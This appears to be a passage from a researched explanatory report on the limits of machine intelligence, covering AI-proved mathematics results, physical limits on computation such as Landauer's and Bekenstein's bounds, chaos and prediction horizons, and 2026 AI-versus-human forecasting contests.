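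Doubling each time, as in 1, 2, 4, 8, gives a set of n numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, and the largest number is half of 2^n. Mathematicians had found such sets whose largest number is only 22 per cent of 2^n. Erdős conjectured that this percentage can't fall below some fixed limit above zero, however large the set. Adamczewski and Bloom report that GPT-6 Astra proved him wrong by showing that for any percentage above zero, some sets go below it.

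A faster search for example sets of numbers couldn't have settled this, because any finite number of examples would still leave room for some lower fixed percentage. GPT-6 Astra used linear algebra to describe an endless series of square tables of fractions, with properties that let it build a suitable set from each. Bloom found the proof easier to understand after recasting it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points. The proof doesn't show how large a set must be to go below a particular percentage. The problem had been open for 95 years, and the quicker of the two successful attempts took 27 hours.

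### Speed, numbers or better ideas

Speed alone does not seem to explain these results, because a typical one took surprisingly little thinking. On 6 October, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems, and its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates this at between 1 and 20 million tokens. Twenty million tokens is about 15 million words. A person thinking in words at the pace of speech, 150 a minute, would take about 1,700 hours to get through them, or one working year.

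Counting failures raises the figure, because OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems, or eleven for every one on which it got a result. If failures took as long as successes, each result took at most about eleven working years of thought. Mathematicians have spent longer than that on many famous problems. Speed explains why the model needed hours rather than years, but it doesn't explain why the model succeeded on problems where people had already spent those years. Words are a crude measure of thought, though, and one person's year may contain many ideas that are never put into words.

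The number of machines explains even less about any single result. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. But the number of machines matters a great deal for the total number of results. No university could set 4,000 expert mathematicians to work on 4,000 different problems in the same few weeks. Some problems may have stayed open mainly because few people had tried them. Bloom writes that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved earlier were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. Lack of attention can't explain why the problems at the top of djbinder's list stayed open, because they are there for being mentioned in so many papers.

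Breadth of knowledge probably accounts for much of the rest. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. OpenAI's model used it in its solutions to two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart". Sauer knew the trick but hadn't applied it to either. A person can master only a few areas of mathematics in a lifetime, while a model trained on most of the literature can try a tool from one area on a problem in any other.

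Some of the ideas were also new. Mathematicians have long wanted to know how many colours it takes to paint an infinite flat surface so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey showed that four aren't enough, by finding a network of 1,581 points that needs five. OpenAI's model then showed that five aren't enough either, by proving that any colouring with five colours could be turned into a tidier kind, in which each colour has a measurable area, and that no tidy colouring with five colours exists. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, had assumed that the model searched for a larger network. Others had studied tidy colourings, but Gasarch writes that using them to prove something about all colourings is new.

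djbinder found no support for the idea that AI does best on problems where a single lucky find is enough, such as one example that refutes a general claim. Among the top 300 problems, such counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results from the past decade. Leech and colleagues likewise count only 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results.

### Why the proofs don't break the limits

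None of this contradicts complexity theory. Proofs are easy to check but hard to find, and if P and NP are different, no fast method can find a proof of reasonable length for every statement that has one. But the Riemann hypothesis is a single statement, and a mind can prove it without a method that works for all the others. OpenAI's model made no progress on about nine in ten of the problems it tried, which is what a powerful but limited problem-solver would do.

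Several of the new results are proofs of limits. In November, models from Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a conjecture known as VP ≠ VNP, a simpler relative of P ≠ NP that deals with calculations using only additions and multiplications. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that it concerns the permanent, a number calculated from an n-by-n table of numbers. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent eventually grows faster than any fixed power of n. The best known method takes about 2^n steps, so the true growth could be anywhere between the two.

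Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, reports a proof that quantum computers can't get around such limits through one kind of enormous speed-up, on yes-or-no questions about huge amounts of random data. OpenAI's October results include a proof that no algorithm can tell, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, addition and multiplication, whether it has a solution in fractions. More speed wouldn't help, because there is no general method to speed up.

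P versus NP may become the best test of what machine research can do. Fortnow thinks that using AI on it now is "like getting many cavemen working together to get to the moon", because mathematicians have no good approach and far too much remains to be discovered first. A reader of Computational Complexity objected that people have sometimes needed centuries to solve problems that once looked hopeless, and that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of research in months. Fortnow's comparison would be fair if AI only added more researchers using existing methods. The proof about colouring the plane suggests that AI can also develop new methods, though nobody knows how many P versus NP would need.

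## What limits does physics set on how fast and how much a mind can think?

When there is no shortcut, a mind has to take every step of a calculation, and each step takes energy, time and space. Some of the limits this puts on thought are too remote to matter in practice, but others already cause problems for chip designers. Yampolskiy accepts that physics limits thought but suspects that the limits are too remote to matter.

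We need an estimate of how much computation the brain does to judge how far away a physical limit is. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody knows how many operations it performs, partly because there is no agreed definition of an operation. If it has 10^14 connections between neurons and each passes on ten signals a second, the total is 10^15 signals a second. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

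### The price of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit, a single 0 or 1, always releases some heat. The minimum is:

energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature the minimum energy per erasure is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so the brain's 20 watts would be enough for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second, or seven million for every signal in our estimate.

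Erasing information takes energy because the basic laws of physics are reversible, which means information can't be destroyed. When a machine sets a memory cell to 0, whether it held 0 or 1, the cell no longer shows its earlier value. That information passes into the random motion of the surrounding molecules, which is heat.

Landauer's bound applies only to steps that lose information. Swapping 0 and 1 loses nothing, because a second swap restores the original. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, loses information because three different pairs of inputs give 0. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can use only steps that lose nothing, so in principle a machine could think without producing heat. However, *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) points out that in practice every machine makes errors. Correcting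 them erases information, because it turns several possible wrong states into one right state.

Erasing information faster takes more energy. According to *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026), a machine can reach Landauer's minimum only if it stays in balance with its surroundings throughout, so any erasure that finishes in a finite time uses more energy than the minimum. Ordinary computer memory can't reach the minimum even when it works very slowly. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) reports measurements on cells that used more than the minimum even with effectively unlimited time.

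The minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls with temperature. At 3 kelvins, roughly the temperature of deep space, it is a hundredth of what it is in a warm room. But cooling a computer on Earth saves no energy overall, because even a perfect refrigerator would use all the energy saved to pump the heat back up to room temperature.

### One kilogram of computer

Quantum mechanics limits speed more directly. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, a paper from 2000, worked out the most that a one-kilogram computer could do. The calculation uses the Margolus-Levitin theorem, which gives the shortest time in which a physical system can change into a clearly distinguishable state, as a bit does when it flips from 0 to 1. With an average energy E, the change takes at least h/4E seconds, where h is Planck's constant (6.63 × 10^−34 joule-seconds). This leads to a ceiling:

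operations per second = 4E/h

By Einstein's formula E = mc², one kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10^16 joules of energy, which allows about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. Splitting the energy equally among a billion parts of the machine doesn't change this total, because each part would run a billion times slower than a single part using all the energy.

To reach that figure, the computer would have to turn its entire mass into energy and use all that energy for calculation. Lloyd compares the resulting memory, a plasma at about a billion degrees, to a thermonuclear explosion. Even with one error in every ten billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, about the output of the sun. Lloyd also considers a computer that leaves its atoms intact and stores one bit on each nucleus. It could perform about 10^40 operations a second, the equivalent of 10^25 brains. But if just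 one operation in a billion erased a bit at room temperature, the one-kilogram computer would give off 29 gigawatts of heat, about the electrical output of 29 large power stations.

Lloyd's figure of 5 × 10^50 also assumes that every operation moves the machine to a clearly distinguishable state. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, showed that this is false in general by designing a quantum computer whose state is spread over many steps of the calculation at once. It passes through only about three fully distinguishable states, however many steps the calculation has, so it can perform far more operations than its energy seems to allow. Jordan concludes that energy alone doesn't limit speed, and that we also need limits on how densely a machine can pack information and how fast signals travel. Lloyd's number is a useful benchmark for one kind of machine,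 but nobody has proved that it applies to all of them.

Memory has a ceiling too. A region of limited size and energy has only a limited number of states that anyone could tell apart, and the physicist Jacob Bekenstein calculated how much information it can hold:

bits = 2πER/(ħc ln 2)

R is the radius of the region, c is the speed of light and ħ is h divided by 2π. For ordinary objects, the limit in bits is 2.6 × 10^43 times the mass in kilograms times the radius in metres. An object with the mass and size of a brain could hold about 2.5 × 10^42 bits. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, estimates in *Pigs in Cyberspace* that a brain's contents would fit into fewer than 10^15 bits.

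Only a black hole reaches Bekenstein's bound. Lloyd's kilogram of plasma, in a volume of one litre, would hold just 2 × 10^31 bits. For ordinary matter, *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) cites a design that needs about ten atoms per bit, or 5 × 10^21 bits in a cubic centimetre. That is enough for five million brains, by Moravec's estimate of the brain's memory. Reading speed would limit the use of so much memory, because a machine that read a trillion bits a second would take about 160 years to go through the cubic centimetre once.

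### Fast minds have to be small

Nothing travels faster than light, so the faster a mind thinks, the longer its messages seem to take. Light needs 0.13 seconds to travel to the far side of the Earth and back, a distance of about 40,000 kilometres over the surface. A mind running a million times faster than ours would experience that as a day and a half.

The same delay occurs between the parts of a single mind. Sandberg measures it by dividing the time a signal takes to cross the system by the time one basic step takes. In a brain, signals cover 10 centimetres at about 100 metres a second and a neuron's cycle lasts about a thousandth of a second, so the ratio is about 1. Light is three million times as fast as nerve signals, so a brain-sized machine signalling at light speed could run up to three million times as fast as a brain before its ratio exceeded ours.

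A larger machine has to run more slowly if it is to act as one mind. Sandberg calculates that a humanlike mind at normal speed could spread over about 30,000 kilometres before delays began to slow it down. The table extends this to faster minds.

| Speed compared with a human | Largest size without slowing down | How long a signal to the far side of the Earth and back would seem to take |
|---|---|---|
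| 1 | 30,000 km | 0.13 seconds |
| 1,000 | 30 km | 2 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 30 m | 1.5 days |
| 1,000,000,000 | 3 cm | 4 years |

Bigger systems are still possible if their parts don't wait for one another. The blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* describes a hierarchy in which small groups of processors work quickly and exchange results on slower timescales. A company works similarly when its teams make decisions every hour and its board meets once a month. In Bostrom's terms, a speed superintelligence that grows too large starts to become a collective one, and it can no longer use everything it knows in each thought.

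A black hole is the extreme case of a small, fast computer. If Lloyd's one-kilogram computer were compressed into a black hole, a signal could get around it in about the time one bit takes to flip. But it would evaporate within about 10^−19 seconds, and Reilly and Lloyd doubt that anyone could program it, correct its errors or decode its answer.

### Heat needs room

Light favours compact machines, but heat favours spread-out ones. When a ball doubles in width, it has eight times the volume to produce heat and only four times the surface to lose it from. If it cools only by radiating into empty space, its largest possible radius is:

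radius = 3σT⁴/P

P is the heat produced per cubic metre and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10^−8. Brain tissue produces about 14,000 watts per cubic metre, so a ball of it floating in space at body temperature could have a radius of at most 11 centimetres. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives a limit of 29 centimetres for a solid ball of computer chips that produces 100 watts per cubic centimetre at 3,600 kelvins, which is hot enough to melt the chips. Pumped coolant allows much larger machines, but the pipes take up space and make signals travel farther.

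A brain that ran a million times faster and used the same energy per signal would need 20 megawatts. To stay at 20 watts, it would have to use a millionth of the energy per signal. Landauer's bound would then allow about seven bit erasures per signal at room temperature. So physics doesn't clearly rule out a brain-sized mind that runs a million times faster on a brain's power, but such a mind would have almost no energy to spare.

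Zeus, one of the imaginary computers in Sandberg's study, illustrates a design in which size matters more than speed. It is a diamond sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and nearly twice the mass of the Earth, and it performs up to 10^49 operations a second. Wiring fills almost the whole interior, and the processors form a layer 1,350 metres thick at the surface, rather like the cortex of a brain. A signal takes 0.06 seconds to cross the sphere, long enough for each processor to take 60 billion steps.

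Zeus runs at 4 kelvins and can radiate only 10 gigawatts of heat, which limits it to 2.6 × 10^32 bit erasures a second. That allows one erasure for every 40 million billion operations, so nearly all of them would have to be reversible. Uranos, another of Sandberg's designs, is a swarm of machines around the sun. It has far more power, but messages between its parts take 11 minutes on average.

A third, Chronos, packs the mass of about 200,000 suns into a ball with a radius of 100 kilometres. By Sandberg's formula, a ball of that mass would collapse into a black hole unless it was thousands of times wider or something held it up. Sandberg relies on rapid spinning to prevent the collapse, which makes Chronos much less plausible than the other two.

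The Earth's ability to shed heat also limits how much machines on it can think. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) points out that unlimited fusion power would eventually overheat the planet, because all the energy we use ends up as heat that the Earth has to radiate into space. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. Releasing another 1 per cent of that as heat would warm the planet by roughly 0.7°C, if nothing else changed, and that much power could run 60 trillion human brains. The paper argues that efficiency can't get around this limit. Efficiency can't raise the limit on heat, but it would let machines do more thinking within it.

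### The limits that chips meet first

Today's computers use far more energy than the minimum set by Landauer's bound. A modern transistor uses about 10^−16 joules per operation, according to Reilly and Lloyd, or 35,000 times the minimum. A whole arithmetic operation involves many transistors and uses far more energy. *Evolutionary design of thermodynamic logic gates and their heat emission* (2026) gives a figure of more than 100 million times kT, where Landauer's bound is kT ln 2.

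In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated a more practical ceiling, based on how energy-efficient conventional chips could become. A transistor needs 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy to keep random heat from flipping it, and charging the wires between transistors takes energy too. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 simple operations per joule, about 200 times better than the chips of 2023. They aimed for accuracy only to within a factor of ten.

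The table shows how much computation 20 watts could power. The chip is Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, which performs about 10^15 operations a second on up to 700 watts. The figure for 2026 assumes that efficiency has kept doubling every 2.7 years, the trend Ho and colleagues cite.

| | Operations a second on 20 watts |
|---|---|
| H100 (2023) | 3 × 10^13 |
| Chips of 2026, on trend | 6 × 10^13 |
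| Human brain (assumed) | 10^15 |
| Ceiling for conventional chips | 9 × 10^16 |
| Landauer's bound at room temperature | 7 × 10^21 |

The rows don't count quite the same thing. The chips' operations use 16-bit numbers, the ceiling is for simpler 4-bit operations, and the last row counts erased bits. Still, the table suggests that the brain is about 35 times as efficient as an H100. Reilly and Lloyd put the gap at 100,000 times, but they compare a brain's 20 watts with the megawatts used to train a language model. Training happens once and serves every copy of the model, whereas each brain has to learn for itself, using about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years.

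At a doubling every 2.7 years, conventional chips would reach their ceiling in the early 2040s. Going further would require different hardware, such as reversible circuits, which Ho and colleagues don't consider.

Moving data is often a bigger problem than calculating with it. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 trillionths of a joule and that fetching one bit from memory takes about 5 trillionths. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes over 500 times as much energy as one operation on it. The model in our earlier example uses 100 billion stored numbers for each token, so fetching them all would take 8 joules, while the arithmetic would take only 0.03. Companies reduce the energy used per token by answering many users at once, so that each fetched number serves all of them. But a single chain of thought usually has to wait for the numbers to be fetched again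 at every token, so it is much easier to run a thousand minds side by side than to run one mind a thousand times faster.

Money and factories may be the tightest limits. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5 times a year, while spending on AI hardware has grown 2.5 times a year. If both trends continued for ten years, a dollar would buy 58 times as much computing power, and spending would be 9,500 times as high. A company that spent $10 billion on chips this year would then be spending $95 trillion, most of what the world now produces in a year. It would run out of chips to buy or electricity to run them long before that.

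### How much room is left

Physics rules out unlimited thought. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) uses Landauer's bound, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, to set a cap on runaway AI improvement. It divides the power a data centre can use by that energy. A gigawatt at room temperature allows about 3 × 10^29 erasures a second, whatever software is used. Reversible computing could allow more computation with the same power, but not an infinite amount, because correcting errors still requires erasing bits.

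Walsh goes further and argues that there is little reason to think the limits of intelligence lie far above us, though he expects the physical limits to be much higher for machines than for brains. A gigawatt of H100s would perform as many operations as 1.4 million of our assumed brains. At the ceiling for conventional chips, the same gigawatt would match nearly five billion, and reaching it would require only better versions of the chips we already make. If our figure for the brain is a hundred times too low, the gigawatt would still match 47 million. Any limit close to the human level would therefore have to come from something other than the supply of operations, such as the problems themselves.

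### Why operations are a poor measure of thought

Reilly and Lloyd count every chemical bond that forms or breaks in a living body as an operation. They estimate 10^20 to 10^22 operations a second for one person, about as many as for all the world's computers. By that count a cow performs more operations than a person because it burns more energy. The count therefore doesn't measure thinking, and it doesn't show that the gigawatt could think like five billion people.

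Better methods also achieve more with the same number of operations, as they did in matrix multiplication. Genewein and colleagues report that the number of operations needed to train a program to recognise images as well as AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012, has since fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, ten years would reduce the number of operations needed by a factor of about 59,000.

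Better hardware helps little if a mind has to try every possible program, because each extra bit of program length doubles the search. Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, considers a learner that starts with no knowledge and has to search this way for a program that explains its data. Lloyd estimates in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the whole universe can have performed at most 10^120 operations so far. With that many operations, the learner could be sure of finding only programs of up to about 400 bits, the length of a short sentence. Replacing a brain with Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would give the learner 10^35 times as many operations a second, but in the same time it could search for programs only 116 bits longer, or about 15 letters. Özkural proposes learning step by step, so that each new idea needs only a short search from what the learner already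 knows.

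## What can no amount of intelligence predict?

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one moment. If it could also do the calculations, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain" to it, and it would see the future as clearly as the past. Physics rules out the unlimited computing power this would take. Laplace's intelligence would also need perfect measurements, which no amount of thinking can supply.

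Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, consider a mind with as much thinking power as you like that still has to obey the laws of physics. At some tasks it might not do much better than people, either because people already do them almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or because the tasks are too hard for anyone to do well, however intelligent. Predicting a *chaotic system*, in which tiny differences at the start grow exponentially, is often too hard in this way.

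### Twelve bounces

The research group AI Impacts published Heninger's calculation for a simplified game of pinball. Three discs form a triangle on a flat, frictionless table. Each disc has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between any two is 5 centimetres. A ball moves between the discs at constant speed, along a path that anyone could trace with a ruler and compass. The player wants to keep it bouncing between them as long as possible.

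Imagine two balls that travel towards the same disc on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart.

- They hit the disc at slightly different points. Because the disc is round, its surface faces in slightly different directions at those points, and the angle between the two directions is at least d/R.
- Each ball bounces off at the same angle at which it arrived, which doubles the difference. Their paths now diverge by an angle of at least 2d/R.
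- By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disc, they are at least 2dL/R apart.

With these measurements 2L/R is 5, so each bounce multiplies the distance between the balls by at least five. If they start 10^−10 metres apart, about the width of an atom, they will be at least 2.4 centimetres apart after 12 bounces, because 5^12 is about 244 million. If one ball then hits the middle of a disc, the other will miss it. Two bounces later they could be anywhere on the table.

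The table shows how many bounces it takes for an error in the starting position to outgrow the radius of a disc.

| Error in the starting position | Bounces until the error exceeds 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 1 micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) | 7 |
| 1 nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) | 11 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom's width) | 12 |

Measuring to the width of an atom instead of a millimetre is ten million times more precise, but it gains only ten bounces.

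Even at the quantum limit, a player could predict only about 22 bounces of a pinball. AI Impacts argues that nobody could ever predict more than 12, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes an object's speed less certain the more exactly we fix its position. But the principle matters much less for heavy objects. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre a second, it would allow a starting position about ten million times more exact than an atom's width. An atom's width is still a reasonable limit in practice, because the surfaces of the ball and the discs are made of jiggling atoms.

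### Why better measurements gain so little

The same reasoning works for any system in which errors grow at a steady rate. An error that starts at size ε grows to ε × e^(λt) after a time t, where λ measures how quickly errors grow. If δ is the largest error we can accept, the prediction fails after a time T:

T = (1/λ) × ln(δ/ε)

*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) calls this time the prediction horizon and gives the formula with one extra constant. Because the formula contains a logarithm, every tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same amount of time to the horizon.

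Weather is the best-known example. Heninger and Johnson write that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the usual weather for the place and season. If forecast errors doubled every two days, instruments a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by about 20 days, because errors grow a thousandfold in about ten doublings. The real gain would be smaller, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow much faster and spread to larger features.

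A mind that thought a thousand times faster but used the same weather stations would gain even less. It could remove errors caused by simplifying the calculation, but it couldn't supply measurements nobody had made. Heninger and Johnson note that short-range forecasts have improved steadily, and guess that meteorologists have been using exponentially more computing power on a problem that gets exponentially harder.

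Ganguly adds a limit from logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if a system of axioms and rules is consistent, covers ordinary arithmetic, and could be applied by a computer, then there are statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Ganguly combines this result with chaos theory to argue that no agent that reasons by computation can work out, for every possible environment, how far ahead its predictions will hold. Ganguly only sketches a proof and does not claim new limits in logic or chaos theory.

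Even if the argument is right, it has little bearing on what such an agent could do, because it rules out only a method that works for every environment. A weather service, for example, can find out how far ahead its forecasts are reliable by comparing old forecasts with the weather that followed.

### Playing well without predicting

No one can predict a dozen bounces in pinball, but some people are much better at the game than others. According to AI Impacts, professionals keep the ball out of the chaotic part of the table as much as they can, by catching it with a flipper and then aiming it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers.

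Heninger and Johnson conclude that intelligence becomes much less useful where prediction fails. Critics reply that a capable mind can often act on a system instead of predicting it. On Heninger's table, a player who wanted to plan 12 bounces in advance would have to place the ball to within an atom's width. A player who could nudge the ball after every bounce would need to know its position only to within about 4 millimetres, because one bounce increases that error to 2 centimetres. Engineers can also control some chaotic systems. A double pendulum, in which one rod hangs from the end of another, swings wildly when pushed hard, but a fast enough vibration can hold it upright. And people cope with most weather by building roofs, which keep out rain whether or not anyone predicted it.

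Control lasts only while the player keeps watching the ball and nudging it. A few bounces after the nudges stop, the ball's position is unpredictable again. People can also choose to be unpredictable. Someone who picks each move in rock-paper-scissors by rolling a die will, on average, win a third of the games, draw a third and lose a third, however clever the opponent is.

Much about a chaotic system stays predictable even when no one controls it. Past records show how many wet days Paris usually has in a year, although nobody can predict whether it will rain there on a given day next year. Heninger and Johnson agree that a superintelligence might be better than we are at predicting such statistics, but add that in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

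They also report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, though nobody knows how far this is true of a whole brain. If brains magnify atom-sized differences, even a superintelligence couldn't foresee exactly what a particular person will do next month, and precise, lasting control of that person would be harder. Manipulation usually requires much less precise prediction. For example, a swindler whose letter fools one reader in a thousand doesn't need to know which reader it will be.

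Chaos alone therefore doesn't rule out a mind far more capable than ours. People live in the same chaotic world as chimpanzees and are still far more capable. A sceptic would have to show that people have already found nearly all the patterns worth finding, and also explain why we keep finding new ones.

### Are people already close to the limit?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI can far outperform people, as it has in chess, at only a few real-world mental tasks (*AI as Normal Technology*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). In many others, they argue, people are already close to the *irreducible error*, which remains even when a forecaster uses all the available information perfectly. Chollet similarly thinks intelligence has an upper bound, but Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the limit to the events being forecast rather than to the forecaster's mind.

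Suppose a bent coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time. A common way to grade a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, where heads counts as 1 and tails as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 70 per cent will average 0.21, and one who always says 60 per cent will average 0.22. Nobody who has to forecast before the toss can average less than 0.21, so a superintelligence could improve on the second forecaster by only 0.01.

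But the limit depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose the 70 per cent is an average for a bag of coins, half of which land heads 90 per cent of the time and half 50 per cent. Someone who can tell the two kinds apart by sight will average 0.17. An error that looks irreducible to one forecaster may only be due to a clue that nobody has noticed yet.

Based on their claim, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They admitted that it was unclear how much allowance to make for minor human failings, such as giving a 90 per cent chance to events that happen only 80 per cent of the time.

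### The forecasting contests of 2026

Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, runs a seasonal contest called the Metaculus Cup. The site calls it its most popular tournament for humans, though bots can enter but not compete for prizes. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places. This was the first time an AI had won, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

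Luck plays a part in any single forecasting contest. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI systems held five of the top ten places a few weeks before one contest ended. If those ten forecasters had been equally good and finished in random order, there would have been a two-in-nine chance of AI systems taking both top places. De Neufville, who works with a company that makes AI forecasters, compares these contests to exhibition matches.

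Rankings among all entrants can also make machines look better at forecasting than they are, because machines can keep answering questions without tiring. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of more than 1,100 entrants in the spring Cup, but also 33rd of the 54 forecasters who had answered most of the questions.

Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Each team's forecast combines its members' forecasts. The table shows the bot team's average score per question, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A negative score means the professionals did better.

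| Season | Bot team's score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 (May–August) | −0.26 | No |

The score is based on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a team that gives the right answer a probability of 61 per cent scores 20 points more than a team that gives it 50 per cent. A lead of 0.26 points corresponds to 50.13 per cent against 50 per cent, a difference far too small to distinguish from luck.

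Adding more bots to the team made the result worse. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer because the weaker bots made the combined forecast less accurate. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

A third comparison had a similar result. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute warns that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has had to extrapolate since.

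Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters can see the market price, which is already a probability estimate. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 442 forecasters did worse on these questions than they would have by copying the price, and none reliably did better. The superforecasters and the best AI system came closest. A tie on these questions may therefore show only that both sides can read a price. It could also mean that the price already reflects nearly everything anyone could know, which would support Narayanan and Kapoor.

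### What a tie shows about a ceiling

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have been proved wrong or soon will be. That is premature for forecasting. The Cup is evidence against their prediction, but in the stricter contest AI systems have matched human forecasters without beating them. Both contests also cover much more than geopolitics. A typical question in the spring was how many cars Tesla would deliver.

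The tie doesn't confirm the prediction either. If people were close to a ceiling, we would expect machines to catch up quickly and then stop improving, and the last two rows of the table fit that pattern. But two seasons are too few to show that progress has stopped, because bots that were about to overtake the professionals would also be level with them for a while. The evidence for a ceiling would be stronger if the bots stayed level with the professionals for several years while AI kept improving at other tasks.

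Forecasters' scores alone can't show how close they are to the limit of what can be predicted, because scores depend on the questions. As *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, a perfect record means nothing if the questions are about whether the sun will rise. We can only compare forecasters with one another, and two forecasters can tie whether they are both near the limit or far from it.

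Some evidence suggests that the professionals and the bots haven't both reached the limit. Two perfect forecasters with the same information would always give the same probabilities and so get the same scores. Yet Metaculus found that the professionals outscored the bots on 64 per cent of the questions in the spring, while the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. At least one team was therefore making avoidable mistakes or lacked information the other had. With the bent coin, forecasts of 80 and 60 per cent would tie at 0.22, but their average would score the best possible 0.21. The room for improvement in this example is small, and nobody knows how large it is for real events.

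De Neufville describes weaknesses in AI forecasters that developers could fix. The forecasters can't read some web pages that people can, and they are sometimes too confident in their reasoning. Human crowds make avoidable mistakes too. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were biased in a consistent direction in some of the most important areas. A forecaster who knows about a consistent bias can correct for it.

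Human and AI forecasters can also make the same mistake. Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that the best of both have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. The proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, came in November. One such error could be bad luck, but underestimating progress every year suggests that both groups were missing something.

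Politics may be harder to predict than technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would suggest. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions about AI from 2021. The technical predictions held up, while those about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly didn't. But this is one person's record, and it can't show whether a better forecaster would have done well on the political questions.

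Even if machines never become much more accurate than the best people, they can produce forecasts far faster. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour, and mentions an AI forecaster that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. Human slowness limits how many questions people can forecast, though Narayanan and Kapoor consider it irrelevant to most tasks. Alexander says a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks to work on one problem.

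Planning requires a harder kind of forecast, because someone choosing between two policies needs to know what would happen under each. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on such "if" questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same saved position with a single decision changed. Nobody can replay a real policy decision, so forecasters never find out what the rejected policy would have done.

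## How much does faster thinking speed up work that depends on experiments?

When nobody can predict a result, someone has to run the experiment and wait. Kelly's argument against a sudden leap in technology is based on this delay. In his 2008 Technium post *Thinkism*, he used the word "thinkism" for the belief that a mind can solve problems just by thinking cleverly enough.

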